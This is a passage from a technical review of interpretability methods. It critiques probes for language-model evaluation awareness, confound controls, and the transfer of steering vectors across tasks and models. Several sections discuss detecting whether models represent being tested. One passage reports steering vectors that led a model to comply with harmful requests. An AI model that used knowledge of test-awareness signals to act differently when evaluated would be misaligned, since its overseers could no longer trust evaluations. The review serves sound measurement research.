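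Transfer to the factual questions rules out a probe that responds only to features of mathematics problems, since such a probe would have performed at chance on them. It doesn't rule out a probe that responds to the framing text, because Li and colleagues put the same framing templates around the new questions. A program that searched for the word "scored" would also transfer perfectly. The only alternative Li and colleagues consider is a task-specific shortcut, but a shortcut based on the template would work on any task that used the same template.

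Other results in the study are inconclusive. The six probe directions are nearly orthogonal, but six unrelated pieces of wording could also produce this. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, a probe detected the evaluation framing with 99% accuracy after the first layer, which suggests a signal close to the words themselves. But Li and colleagues found that probes from the earliest layers transferred poorly, so simple word detection doesn't explain all the results. A probe from a deeper layer might detect the meaning of the sentence about scoring, not just its words, without detecting a general sense of being tested.

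The result for Llama-4-Scout is also very uncertain. All its transfer accuracies are multiples of 0.25, which suggests only about four test prompts per variable. If so, 0.54 is 13 correct answers out of 24, with a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.72. This interval is too wide to tell failed transfer from moderate transfer.

A stronger test would use new framings as well as new questions. Noël found an average cosine of only 0.37 between directions from different framings, so a direction could well fail this test.

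Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested directions on text that didn't share the template of the extraction prompts. They extracted the directions from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, then scored real chats and prompts from an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 in all six models. However, the two test classes came from different sources, so they also differed in topic and format. Random directions did worse, which makes it unlikely that an arbitrary direction would separate the classes this well, but a direction that tracked formality could also have done better than a random one.

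### How well a direction without content can score

Noël measured how much a difference in source can contribute to published scores for evaluation awareness. The usual test set has 400 items, with synthetic multiple-choice questions as the "testing" items and real user requests as the "deployment" items. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.993 on held-out items, using words such as "choice" for testing and "write" for deployment. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.595.

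When classes differ this much, even a direction with no relation to the concept may separate them. Let Δμ be the difference of means on the test set and $\Sigma_W$ the covariance within each class. Along a random direction in *d* dimensions, the squared gap between the class averages is |Δμ|²/*d* on average, and the variance within a class is tr($\Sigma_W$)/*d*, where the trace tr adds up the variances of all the coordinates. The number of dimensions cancels:

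$$\frac{\text{average squared gap}}{\text{average variance}} = \frac{|\Delta\mu|^2}{\text{tr}(\Sigma_W)}$$

So a random direction is useful whenever the gap is large relative to the total scatter, regardless of the number of dimensions. For Noël's data, this formula predicts an average AUROC of 0.570 at a single layer, and the measured value was 0.599.

The usual score raises this baseline further because it takes the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5, above or below, across all layers. To find what a meaningless direction would score, Noël took the prompt pairs behind Archit Manek's published directions and randomly reversed the signs of the paired differences before averaging, leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Random signs are a fair control because Manek's pairs, unlike Noël's own, vary a lot from one to the next.

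The content-free directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores across four models and two prompt layouts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the content-free average was 0.220 with one layout and 0.203 with the other. No model's published score exceeded its content-free average by two standard deviations under both layouts. The models may still represent being tested, but these scores are weak evidence for it.

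### Choosing the trend by choosing the framing

Noël's second result concerns whether evaluation awareness rises or falls with model size, a question on which two published studies disagree. Noël scored four sizes of Qwen2.5 with directions that differed only in their deployment framing. All the directions used the same evaluation framing, about a supervised trial.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
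|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Noël split the test items in half and, in each half, fitted the trend across the four models separately for all 36 pairs of framings. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, so most of the variation in slope comes from the framing rather than the items. This makes noise a less likely explanation for the differences, even though four models are few for a correlation. The trend was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, and the correlations in both published studies fall within the range across the 36 pairs.

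### Why more framings help where more items do not

A variance-component analysis divides the variation in a set of scores among its sources. Suppose model A scores 0.20 under one framing and 0.10 under another, while model B scores 0.10 and 0.20. Each model and each framing averages 0.15, so all the variance comes from the interaction between model and framing, because the models' ranking reverses when the framing changes.

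Noël's scores for the four Qwen2.5 models are close to this extreme. The model accounted for only 0.8% of the variance, and the interaction between framing and model was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between items and model. To see what this means for a comparison of models, suppose a study averages each model's score over *k* pairs of framings and *n* blocks of items. The reliability is the share of the variance in these averages that comes from stable differences between models:

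$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma^2_{m}}{\sigma^2_{m} + \sigma^2_{mf}/k + \sigma^2_{mi}/n + \sigma^2_{\text{res}}/(kn)}$$

The four variances are those of the model, the framing-by-model interaction, the item-by-model interaction and the remainder. Adding items raises *n* but doesn't reduce the large framing term. With one pair of framings, the reliability is 0.018, and unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited framings with the existing items would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that about nine pairs of framings would reach the conventional reliability of 0.80 if the models really differ as much as their published scores do. With the smaller differences Noël measured, no number of framings would be enough without more items.

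The 0.8% doesn't carry over to other models. In two other families, the model accounted for 3.2% and 13.1%, although its interaction with the framing was larger in both. These estimates come from only four to six models per family. But the reasoning applies to cross-decoding, where a test on many questions within one framing still samples only one framing.

### What each control can detect

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects the model's representation or the probe's ability to learn. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Noël uses content-free directions to adapt this idea to directions not trained on the test labels.

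| Control | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train on shuffled labels | Leaks between training and test data, and gains from picking the best of many layers | Shared cues, because shuffling breaks their link with the labels too |
| Train on a control task | A probe flexible enough to memorise its inputs | Shared cues that are easy to read from the activations |
| Score content-free directions | Test classes so different that many directions separate them | Which difference the real probe uses |
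| Train on word counts or length alone | Surface cues that predict the labels | Whether the probe uses those cues |
| Test where concept and cue are opposed | A probe that follows the cue instead of the concept | Cues that nobody has thought of |

A text-only baseline is most informative when it is trained on task set A and tested on task set B, like the probe. If a word-count classifier trained on A also predicts the labels in B, shared wording is enough to explain the probe's success. If word counts predict the labels only within each set, the wording cues differ between the sets and can't easily explain the transfer.

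In an opposed set, every positive example lacks the cue and every negative example has it. A probe that follows the cue has an AUROC below 0.5 on this set. A high AUROC is harder to interpret, because a probe that responds only to the absence of the cue also scores 1. The same probe therefore needs testing on ordinary examples too. The expectation-inverted lies in Ying and colleagues' study are an opposed set, since the honest statements there are the false ones.

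### Measuring sensitivity to a named cue

A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still depend strongly on a cue. Suppose the concept *T* and the cue *N* are each 0 or 1, and one probe's score is *T* while another's is *T* + 0.5*N*. The second probe gives negative examples a score of 0 or 0.5 and positive examples a score of 1 or 1.5, so both probes have an AUROC of 1, but only the second probe's score changes when the cue does.

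Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses this example to motivate a test of how strongly probes depend on a nuisance, a feature that is distinct from the concept but may be correlated with it. Klein trained 70 standard probes per setting, covering several estimators at seven depths of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In the most correlated training data, the nuisance matched the concept label in 90% of examples.

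Klein then edited test texts to change only the nuisance. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, for example, a language model swapped the pronouns, gendered nouns and first names. Two language models judged the edits, and the main results include only the edits that both accepted. The sensitivity is the average change in a probe's score after such an edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two concept classes. A sensitivity of 0.5 means changing the nuisance moves the score halfway to the other class.

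The ranges below cover the probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01.

| Concept and nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service; opinion of its food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse; gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review; use of "I" or "we" | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |
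| Negative product review; use of negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |

Equally accurate occupation probes could differ more than fourfold in their sensitivity to gender. Replacing neutral words with synonyms barely changed the scores, so the effect isn't just a result of editing the text. The rank correlation between AUROC and gender sensitivity changed sign across settings, so a higher AUROC didn't reliably mean lower sensitivity.

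The dependence came mainly from the training data. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews, while "I" and "we" are about equally common in positive and negative reviews. Yet once the training data linked the first-person cue to the label, probes relied on it at least as strongly as on negation. When the nuisance was equally common in both classes, the average sensitivity of the most accurate probes stayed within 0.08 of zero, except for restaurant reviews. There it reached 0.28 in Qwen, probably because the directions for opinions of food and service overlap.

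Natural task sets often share correlations, which can confound cross-decoding tests. In Klein's source data, 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. Two groups that each sampled biographies like these could find that their occupation probes transfer well, even though both probes partly detect gender.

Klein reduced the problem by choosing probes differently. Picking the standard probe with the highest AUROC on development examples where concept and nuisance were opposed lowered the sensitivity to food in Qwen from 0.69 to 0.54. Adding probes trained after erasing the nuisance lowered it to 0.34. In the four settings, the average loss of AUROC was at most 0.012. The size of these effects is less certain than their direction, because the two judges often disagreed and some edits probably changed more than the nuisance. For negation, two other language models rated 12% and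 22% of a sample of accepted edits as wrong.

### A checklist for a new task set

A new set should break the link between the label and every cue that could explain the transfer, while leaving the concept intact.

1. List the features that separate the classes in both existing sets. Training a word-count classifier and reading its heaviest words will often reveal some that nobody suspected.
2. For wording, write several new framings for each side of the contrast, preferably with an author who hasn't seen the old ones. Keep whole framings out of the training data.
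3. For format, include all four combinations of concept and format, as Devbunova did, and report each one separately.
4. For length, match the two classes within narrow bins. Equal averages aren't enough, because the distributions can still differ.
5. For source and topic, take both classes from the same source, or edit one text into both versions with as few changes as possible.
6. For user expectation, include users who expect the true answer and users who expect the false one, with both true and false replies to each.
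7. Check the rewritten texts for accidental cues, such as filled-in answers, and have people confirm the labels without knowing which version they are reading.
8. Run the text-only baseline again. If it still transfers, at least one link has survived.

### When the new set is too different

Breaking many links at once creates the opposite risk: a new set may differ so much from the training set that the probe fails even though the model represents the same concept in both. For example, Devbunova's free-form evaluation prompts are only the opening turns of benchmark dialogues and may not look like a test to anyone. The standard probe's 0% on them could mean that it detects only exam format, or that these prompts barely express the concept. The rewritten user requests are better evidence that the probe detects format, because it gave a positive answer there that only the format can easily explain.

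The readout can also cause a transfer test to fail. In one model, Nemotron-49B, Heidari and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.8 at the last token in the earliest layers but roughly chance in all later ones. When they averaged the scores over all tokens, the middle layers separated the classes. Testing only the last token of a middle layer would have led them to conclude that the direction didn't transfer.

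If a probe trained within the new set also fails there, the failed transfer could be due to either a different concept or a bad set. A second concept can serve as a positive control. For example, if a sentiment probe still works after the same change of format and topic but the truth probe doesn't, a general shift in the activations is a less likely explanation for the failure.

Changing one feature at a time also helps. Suppose a probe's AUROC is 0.95 on the original set, 0.93 with new wording, and 0.60 with both new wording and a new format. The format is then the likely cause, and testing the old wording in the new format can show whether the drop requires both changes. If the probe also labels most negative examples in the old format as positive, it was probably relying on the format. If its scores in the new format are just scattered, the shift itself may have disrupted the probe.

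## Testing whether two directions change the model in the same way

Two directions can rank examples in the same order and still have different effects when added to a model's activations. For example, the domain-general truth direction in Llama detected falsehoods well, but adding it did not make answers more truthful. Cross-steering, the counterpart of cross-decoding for steering vectors, compares these effects directly. It adds the vector from task set A to the activations while the model works on task set B, and vice versa.

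### The procedure

1. Extract $v_A$ and $v_B$ with the same estimator, framing, layer and token position, and set test items aside in both task sets. Differences of means are the usual choice, since the best probe is often a weak steering vector.
2. Fix a measure of behaviour for B in advance, such as the log-odds of the true answer over the best false one.
3. Add each vector at several strengths on text unrelated to either task, and measure how far the model's next-token predictions shift. For each vector, choose the strength that gives the same shift.
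4. Steer B's test items with $v_A$, with $v_B$ and with several random vectors, each at its own matched strength.
5. Subtract the average effect of the random vectors from the other two effects, and divide what remains for $v_A$ by what remains for $v_B$.
6. Exchange A and B and repeat.

Suppose $v_B$ raises the share of truthful answers by 20 percentage points, $v_A$ by 14 and the random vectors by 4. Then $v_A$ has (14 − 4) / (20 − 4) = 63% of the effect of $v_B$, compared with 14 / 20 = 70% if the effect of the random vectors is not subtracted.

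Sadeghi and Becker compared directions within a model at equal levels of side effect, measured by the shift in step 3. They steered at six strengths and interpolated in the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is roughly proportional to steering strength when that strength is small. They caution that directions that cause equal shifts on neutral text may not disrupt the task equally.

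Sadeghi and Becker's experiment with factual questions illustrates why the random vectors are necessary. They steered LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma toward "unknown" with a vector equal to the mean activation on questions the models couldn't answer minus the mean on questions they could. On questions where a model had given a wrong answer that it rarely repeated when asked again, the vector raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, respectively. Random vectors with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the "unknown" vector.

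A second outcome was not specific to the vector. Some wrong answers were to questions that the model had answered correctly in at least one of five other attempts. Steering with the vector corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these, while random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. With only 33 to 71 such questions per model, there are too few to distinguish the two sets of figures, so the results don't show that the vector helped the models retrieve facts.

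Two vectors can also have the same average effect while changing different items, as when $v_A$ improves one half of the test items and $v_B$ the other half. Correlating their effects item by item would reveal this. Reporting gains and losses separately also helps. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Gemma-3 12B to mention hints in its reasoning, one vector made 22% of the responses to a set of hard science questions mention a hint they had previously left out, but made 16% stop mentioning it. The net gain of 6 points understates how much the vector changed the model's responses.

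### Differences that do not affect the output

Two vectors with a low cosine can have the same effect if they differ only in ways to which the rest of the model doesn't respond. The Jacobian makes this precise. Let *o*(*h*) be the model's logits, the scores for all possible next tokens before the model turns them into probabilities. For a small strength α,

$$o(h+\alpha v) \approx o(h) + \alpha Jv$$

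The Jacobian *J* has a row for each token in the vocabulary and a column for each coordinate of the activation. Each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one coordinate. The null space of *J* contains the vectors $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$. To first order, adding such a vector to the activation changes no logit, so *v* and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the logits.

This suggests a third weighting for the cosine, besides the task covariance and the vocabulary. If we set $M = J^\top J$, the weighted cosine becomes

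$$\cos_M(u,v) = \frac{u^\top J^\top J\,v}{|Ju|\,|Jv|}$$

which is the ordinary cosine between the two changes in the logits. In the earlier example of (1, 5) and (1, −5), where the output responds only to the first coordinate, the plain cosine is −0.92 but the weighted one is 1.

Since *J* differs from prompt to prompt, *M* should be the average of $J^\top J$ over the prompts of interest. The comparison doesn't require computing all of *M*. One can add a small multiple of each vector separately, record how the logits change on every prompt, join the changes into one long list per vector, and take the cosine between the lists.

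Logits are not quite the right scale, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and large changes to very unlikely tokens hardly matter. If *p* is the vector of next-token probabilities, the matrix $F = \text{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ corrects for both, and $M = J^\top F J$ replaces $J^\top J$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence that a small push causes is then approximately

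$$K \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\, v^\top J^\top F J\, v$$

Matching the side effect of two vectors therefore amounts to giving them equal length under this weighting, averaged over neutral text.

The Jacobian has to come from the layer where one adds the vector. At the last layer, it is the model's output matrix, if we ignore the final normalisation, so the weighting is close to the one based on the vocabulary. For earlier layers, *J* also includes the response of every later layer, and the two weightings can be very different. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are the mean activation on prompts that contain worked examples of a task minus the mean on prompts without examples. Some of these vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time when added to a model. But when Nadaf multiplied them directly by the output matrix, the 50 highest-scoring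 tokens included almost no correct answers, so a comparison based on the vocabulary would not have captured their effect.

This analysis holds only to first order. At the strengths people use for steering, the model's response may be nonlinear, and two vectors with the same *Jv* can then have different effects on the model.

### More than 800 orthogonal vectors that produce code

Nadaf cites an extreme case of different vectors with similar effects, an experiment that found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors, each of which made a model write computer code. The model was Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. The experimenters began with a vector of length 7 that, when added at layer 8, made the model answer almost any request with a Python program. They then searched for others:

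1. Record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens of one prompt, while steering with the original vector.
2. Start a new vector at layer 8 and use gradient descent to make it reproduce those layer-16 activations.
3. After every step, remove whatever component the new vector has along the original one and along all the vectors found so far.
4. Store the result and start again.

The search found 1,558 vectors before their lengths fell to zero. Roughly the first 800 made the model write code, mostly in Python, while most of the later ones made it either refuse or comply with a harmful request.

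The search trained the vectors to converge at layer 16, so their convergence there is not an independent finding. The model's outputs are better evidence. For about the first 700 vectors, the model's next-token predictions at the end of the prompt were almost the same as with the original vector, and the vectors also produced code on prompts that the search hadn't used.

The 800 orthogonal vectors might all overlap slightly with one effective direction, rather than represent code in 800 separate ways. If the response is linear, they must. Let *r* be the shortest vector with the desired effect on the output. Every other vector with that effect equals *r* plus a vector in the null space, which is orthogonal to *r*. So all the vectors have the same component along *r*, of length |*r*|.

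Orthogonality limits how large this component can be. The squared cosines between mutually orthogonal vectors and any one direction add up to at most 1, so 800 such vectors can have a typical cosine with *r* of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The new vectors had a length of about 20, which allows a typical component of about 0.7 along *r*. The original vector, with a length of 7, would need a cosine of only 0.10 to have the same component.

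This account explains why the new vectors were much longer than the original, and why they stopped producing code when the experimenters shortened them to length 7. But it also predicts that a random vector of length 20 will sometimes produce code. In 2,048 dimensions, the cosines of random vectors with a fixed direction have a standard deviation of 0.022, so about one in 18 would have a cosine above 0.035. Steering with a few hundred random vectors of length 20 would be an easy way to test this.

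The average of 20 vectors keeps their common component, so it should still produce code if the response is linear. Instead, the model refused the request. When the experimenters scaled averages up to about the length of a single vector, the model wrote code again. The response must therefore depend on the vector's length as well as its component along one direction, so the first-order argument is at best part of the explanation.

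It is also unclear whether the model ever uses these directions when it isn't being steered. Gradient descent may have found changes that never occur in ordinary activations but lead to the same state at layer 16. One could test this by recording the model's layer 8 activations while it writes code without steering and checking whether they move along any of the 800 vectors.

### Can behaviour identify a steering vector?

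Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) generalize the null-space argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. A parameter is identifiable if no other value would produce the same observations. They argue that steering vectors are not identifiable, because infinitely many vectors have the same effect on the output, so a vector's effect can't show that the vector represents a concept.

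If $Jv_0 = 0$, then $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$ has the same first-order effect as $v$, so anyone who observes only the output can't tell these vectors apart. More data doesn't help if $Jv_0 = 0$ for every prompt.

How much this matters depends on the size of the shared null space, which the algebra alone doesn't determine. A model's vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of activation coordinates, so the null space of *J* could contain only the zero vector. A direction in the null space for one prompt may also affect the output for another. The argument also applies only to what one can infer from behaviour. A difference of means is computed from recorded activations, so it is well defined regardless of the output, but behaviour alone can't show that the model uses this vector instead of an equivalent one.

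To show that the null space is large in practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. In one test they added a random vector, orthogonal to *v* and equal in length, and measured how much the logits changed. If the added vector lay in the null space, the logits wouldn't change at all.

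The orthogonal addition moved the logits 85% to 105% as far as steering with *v* did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that about 94% of Llama's dimensions are inert. If that is right, and if *v* lay entirely in the other 6% and those dimensions were all equally sensitive, a random vector would move the logits only 24% (√0.06) as far as *v*.

Venkatesh and Kurapath base their conclusion on a different ratio. Its numerator is the distance between the logits under *v* and the logits under *v* plus the orthogonal vector. Its denominator is the distance between the logits under *v* and the logits under an unrelated random vector. The ratio was 0.67 to 0.73 in Qwen and 0.47 to 0.68 in Llama. They take values below 1 as evidence that orthogonal additions are less disruptive than random ones.

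Values below 1 would occur even without a null space. To first order, the numerator is the effect of one vector, and the denominator is the effect of the difference between two. If *v* and the random vector have equal lengths and are at right angles, their difference is √2 times as long as either. A model that responded equally to every direction would therefore give a ratio of 1/√2 = 0.71, in the middle of the Qwen range.

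Llama's lower ratios have a similar explanation. Suppose *v* moves the logits by a distance *b*, and the orthogonal addition moves them by a distance *a*. If a random vector also moves them by *a*, at right angles to the effect of *v*, the ratio is $a/\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ by Pythagoras' theorem.

| Model and trait | Shift from *v* | Shift from the orthogonal addition | Reported ratio | Ratio from Pythagoras |
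|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Llama, sentiment | 87.7 | 61.8 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
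| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Llama, agreeableness | 120.0 | 85.0 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The prediction is within 0.09 of the reported ratio in every row. The ratios therefore reflect right angles and *v* being more effective than a random direction, particularly in Llama, and are not evidence of a null space.

The estimate of the null space's size has a separate problem. Venkatesh and Kurapath based it on the covariance matrix of activations from 200 prompts rather than on the Jacobian. They counted the matrix's singular values above 0.01, which gave 57 to 63 for Llama and 116 to 139 for Qwen. A covariance matrix from 200 examples has a rank of at most 199, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have looked inert whatever the model did. The covariance also shows which directions the activations vary along, rather than which directions affect the output, and Venkatesh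 and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't verified the link between the two.

Their tests of generated text are more favourable to the claim. They used classifiers to score the text for each trait, then compared steering with *v* to steering with *v* plus a random orthogonal vector. They measured the difference with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two average scores in standard deviations. It averaged 0.12 in absolute value in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Two samples of 100 texts with no true difference would give about 0.11, so adding the random vector had no clear effect on the traits.

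This is a weaker result than equivalence. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that a random push changes the logits in a diffuse way that doesn't favour any trait, which seems right. But such a push can still visibly change the text without making it more or less formal. The vectors added in this test also had length 1, which would be a minor disturbance if *v* was much longer. And a *d* of 0.12 is only negligible if steering with *v* itself has a much larger effect, so the two effects need to be compared.

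In further tests, the average *d* over 50 random directions was between 0.24 and 0.29 in three of the ten combinations of model and trait, above the researchers' threshold of 0.2 for equivalence. When they varied the kind of prompt, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute the high values to variance in the classifier scores, but extra noise would normally make *d* smaller by increasing the standard deviation.

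One example in the paper compares two methods of extracting a sentiment vector from Llama. The difference of means and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54, yet the texts steered with them differed by a *d* of only 0.19. Venkatesh and Kurapath describe the vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions, but the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the cosine could equally have been +0.54. If they steered with the orientation that gives −0.54, the similar sentiment scores might also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much.

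A direct test would measure *J* on many prompts, find the directions that change the logits least across all of them, and add those directions at the same length as *v*. If the output then changed far less than with random vectors, the null space would be large enough to matter. The experiment with 800 code vectors is better evidence that many different vectors can have similar effects, as is the earlier result that steering vectors from seven prompt formats worked about equally well despite cosines as low as 0.07. Neither result establishes that a null space is the reason.

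### Does cosine similarity predict steering transfer?

If the model's response were linear and we matched the effect sizes, the share of $v_B$'s effect that $v_A$ reproduces would depend on the Jacobian-weighted cosine. The plain cosine may or may not be a good substitute for it. Three studies allow a comparison.

Nadaf ran the largest of these tests, using function vectors for 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or capital cities, in six models. Each task had eight templates, such as "The opposite of X is" and "What is the antonym of X?" for antonyms. Nadaf extracted a vector from each template and tested it on the other seven, for 56 transfers per task in each model and 4,032 in all.

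An earlier study with three tasks found a correlation of −0.57 between cosine and transfer accuracy. This was an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern across groups is absent or reversed within each group. Steering hardly worked for two of the tasks. If the templates for a failing task happen to have similar vectors, pooling the tasks produces a negative correlation, even though cosine makes no difference to accuracy within any task.

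With 12 tasks, the pooled correlation lay between −0.20 and +0.13, depending on the model. The task alone explained 40% to 58% of the variance in transfer accuracy, and adding the cosine raised R² by at most 0.011. A vector's accuracy on its own template predicted transfer much better, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Most vectors that worked on their own template also transferred well. In the base Llama model, antonym vectors had an accuracy of 0.74 on both their own template and the others, while accuracy for English–Spanish translation fell from 0.83 to 0.66.

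These results probably understate how well cosine could predict transfer, for two reasons. First, Nadaf tried many strengths and reported the best accuracy, so a vector with a small useful component could still score well at a high strength. Such a vector would have done worse if the vectors had been compared at strengths with equal side effects. Second, the analysis seems to count each pair of templates at many layers, since it lists 4,616 cases in the base Llama model where the cosine exceeded 0.80 but accuracy was below 0.40, and that model has only 672 pairs. Function vectors work best at early layers, so a pair with a high cosine at a late layer may fail because of the layer. The finding that cosine adds little is sound for Nadaf's measure of transfer, but a test at one layer with equal side effects could give a different result.

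Zeng and colleagues compared the cosine between text and image steering vectors with how well the vectors transferred between the two media. They measured transfer as recovery, the effect of a transferred vector divided by the effect of the vector from the same medium, and averaged it over both directions. Over 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the cosine had a moderate rank correlation (Spearman) of 0.38 with recovery. The Pearson correlation was lower, at 0.22.

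The relationship between cosine and transfer varied by model. In UniAR, the rank correlation reached 0.76 for text vectors applied to images. In Emu3.5, nearly all the cosines were close to zero, but text vectors steered images slightly better than image vectors did, with an average recovery of 1.10. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to weak image vectors. The image vectors' steering score was 0.44 in Emu3.5, compared with 0.83 in UniAR, and because recovery is divided by this score, a low score makes recovery large and unstable. In each of the three models, cosine predicted transfer best in the medium where the native vectors were strongest.

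Recovery also compares each vector over its usable range of strengths and doesn't subtract the effect of a random vector. A judge model picked which of two outputs showed more of the concept, so guessing would be right half the time unless the judge declared a tie. Part of a score of 0.44 could therefore come from any change to the image.

Some of these transfers were asymmetric, so no symmetric measure could have predicted them. For object size, text vectors recovered 112% of the effect on images, averaged over models and layers, but image vectors recovered only 32% of the effect on text. The cosine between two vectors is the same whichever way the transfer goes, but a weighted cosine could differ because the Jacobian for image tokens differs from the one for text tokens.

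In the third study, nearly orthogonal vectors had similar effects. Nguyen and colleagues built their vectors for mentioning hints in four ways. Two were differences of means, one from the model's own responses and one from templates. For the other two, they used gradient descent to find a vector that made certain sentences likely, such as a resolution to consider any hints in the problem. On a benchmark of general knowledge, the share of Gemma-3 12B's responses that mentioned the hint rose by 24 to 28 percentage points with all four kinds of vector. Yet the optimised vectors were almost orthogonal to the differences of means, with cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value.

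The cosines match the effects less closely than they appear to, because the cosines come from vectors for the hard science questions and the large effects come from the general-knowledge questions. On the hard science questions, the mean-difference vector raised mentions of this hint by 6 points, with a 90% interval of plus or minus 9. The four vectors may have had similar effects there because none had much effect.

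Gemma's early-layer vector transferred to the general-knowledge questions despite a cosine of only 0.04 with those questions' own vector. Qwen3.5-9B's vectors from different datasets had cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 but mostly failed to steer. Across all three models, the effect of a transferred vector correlated at 0.97 with the effect of the test dataset's own vector, but at only 0.22 with the transferred vector's effect on its own dataset. Part of the 0.97 arises because both effects share unsteered responses, but the correlation was still 0.75 when Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the items.

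They conclude that vectors from many settings contain a useful intervention. The same pattern would appear if adding almost any vector made Gemma mention hints on certain questions. This is worth checking because tripling the vector's length from 2.5 to 7.5 left the effect on the general-knowledge questions unchanged, at about 28 points. The vectors are also small for this model. Sadeghi and Becker's within-class variances at a deeper layer of Gemma-3 12B correspond to a standard deviation of 63 to 84 per coordinate, and a vector of length 5 can't change any coordinate by more than 5. Testing random vectors of the same length, and a vector of zeros added by the same code, would show how much of the effect depends on the direction.

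### Comparing directions in different models

Two directions from different models have no cosine at all, because the models may have different numbers of coordinates, and even coordinates with the same index have nothing to do with each other. One first needs a map between the two activation spaces. Sadeghi and Becker ran 12,800 neutral texts through their three models and used regularised regression to predict one model's activations from another's:

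$$h_B \approx M_{A\to B}\,h_A + b_{A\to B}$$

A steering vector δ is a displacement of the activation. Moving $h_A$ by δ moves the prediction for $h_B$ by $M_{A\to B}\,\delta$, since the constant cancels, so a steering vector goes through the forward map. A probe is different because it turns an activation into a score. To score B's activations with A's probe, we have to translate them back into A's space, which needs the reverse map:

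$$w_A\cdot h_A \approx w_A\cdot(M_{B\to A}\,h_B + b_{B\to A}) = (M_{B\to A}^\top w_A)\cdot h_B + \text{constant}$$

The probe in B is therefore $M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$, the transpose of the reverse map applied to the original weights.

Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A but with the first multiplied by 10. The displacement (1, 1) in A becomes (10, 1) in B, while the probe (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1). In A, the probe gives the activation (3, 4) a score of 7. The activation becomes (30, 4) in B, and the translated probe still gives 3 + 4 = 7. Sending the probe through the forward map would instead give (10, 1) and a score of 304. Sadeghi and Becker also found in their experiments that each kind of direction transferred well only under its own rule.

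They transferred probes and differences of means for truthfulness and sentiment between every ordered pair of models, for 12 cases in total. The transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred difference of means kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own, and in 11 of the 12 cases this share was smaller than the probe's.

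This is a tendency more than a firm result. Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker set thresholds of 80% for strong sharing and 50% for weak sharing. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. In one case only the probe transferred strongly. The probe and steering both transferred strongly in the other two cases, which tested sentiment with Qwen as the target. The evidence is also limited because the 12 cases share three models and two datasets.

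AUROC also overstates how well the probes transfer, because the target's own probes already score close to the maximum. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 separates the classes by 2.66 standard deviations. If the transferred version loses 30% of that separation, its AUROC falls only to 0.91, which keeps 86% of the above-chance value. When Sadeghi and Becker compared separations, the transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of the separation. In nine of the 12 cases, including all six for truthfulness, that was still more than the steering vectors kept, but the gap was much narrower than with AUROC.

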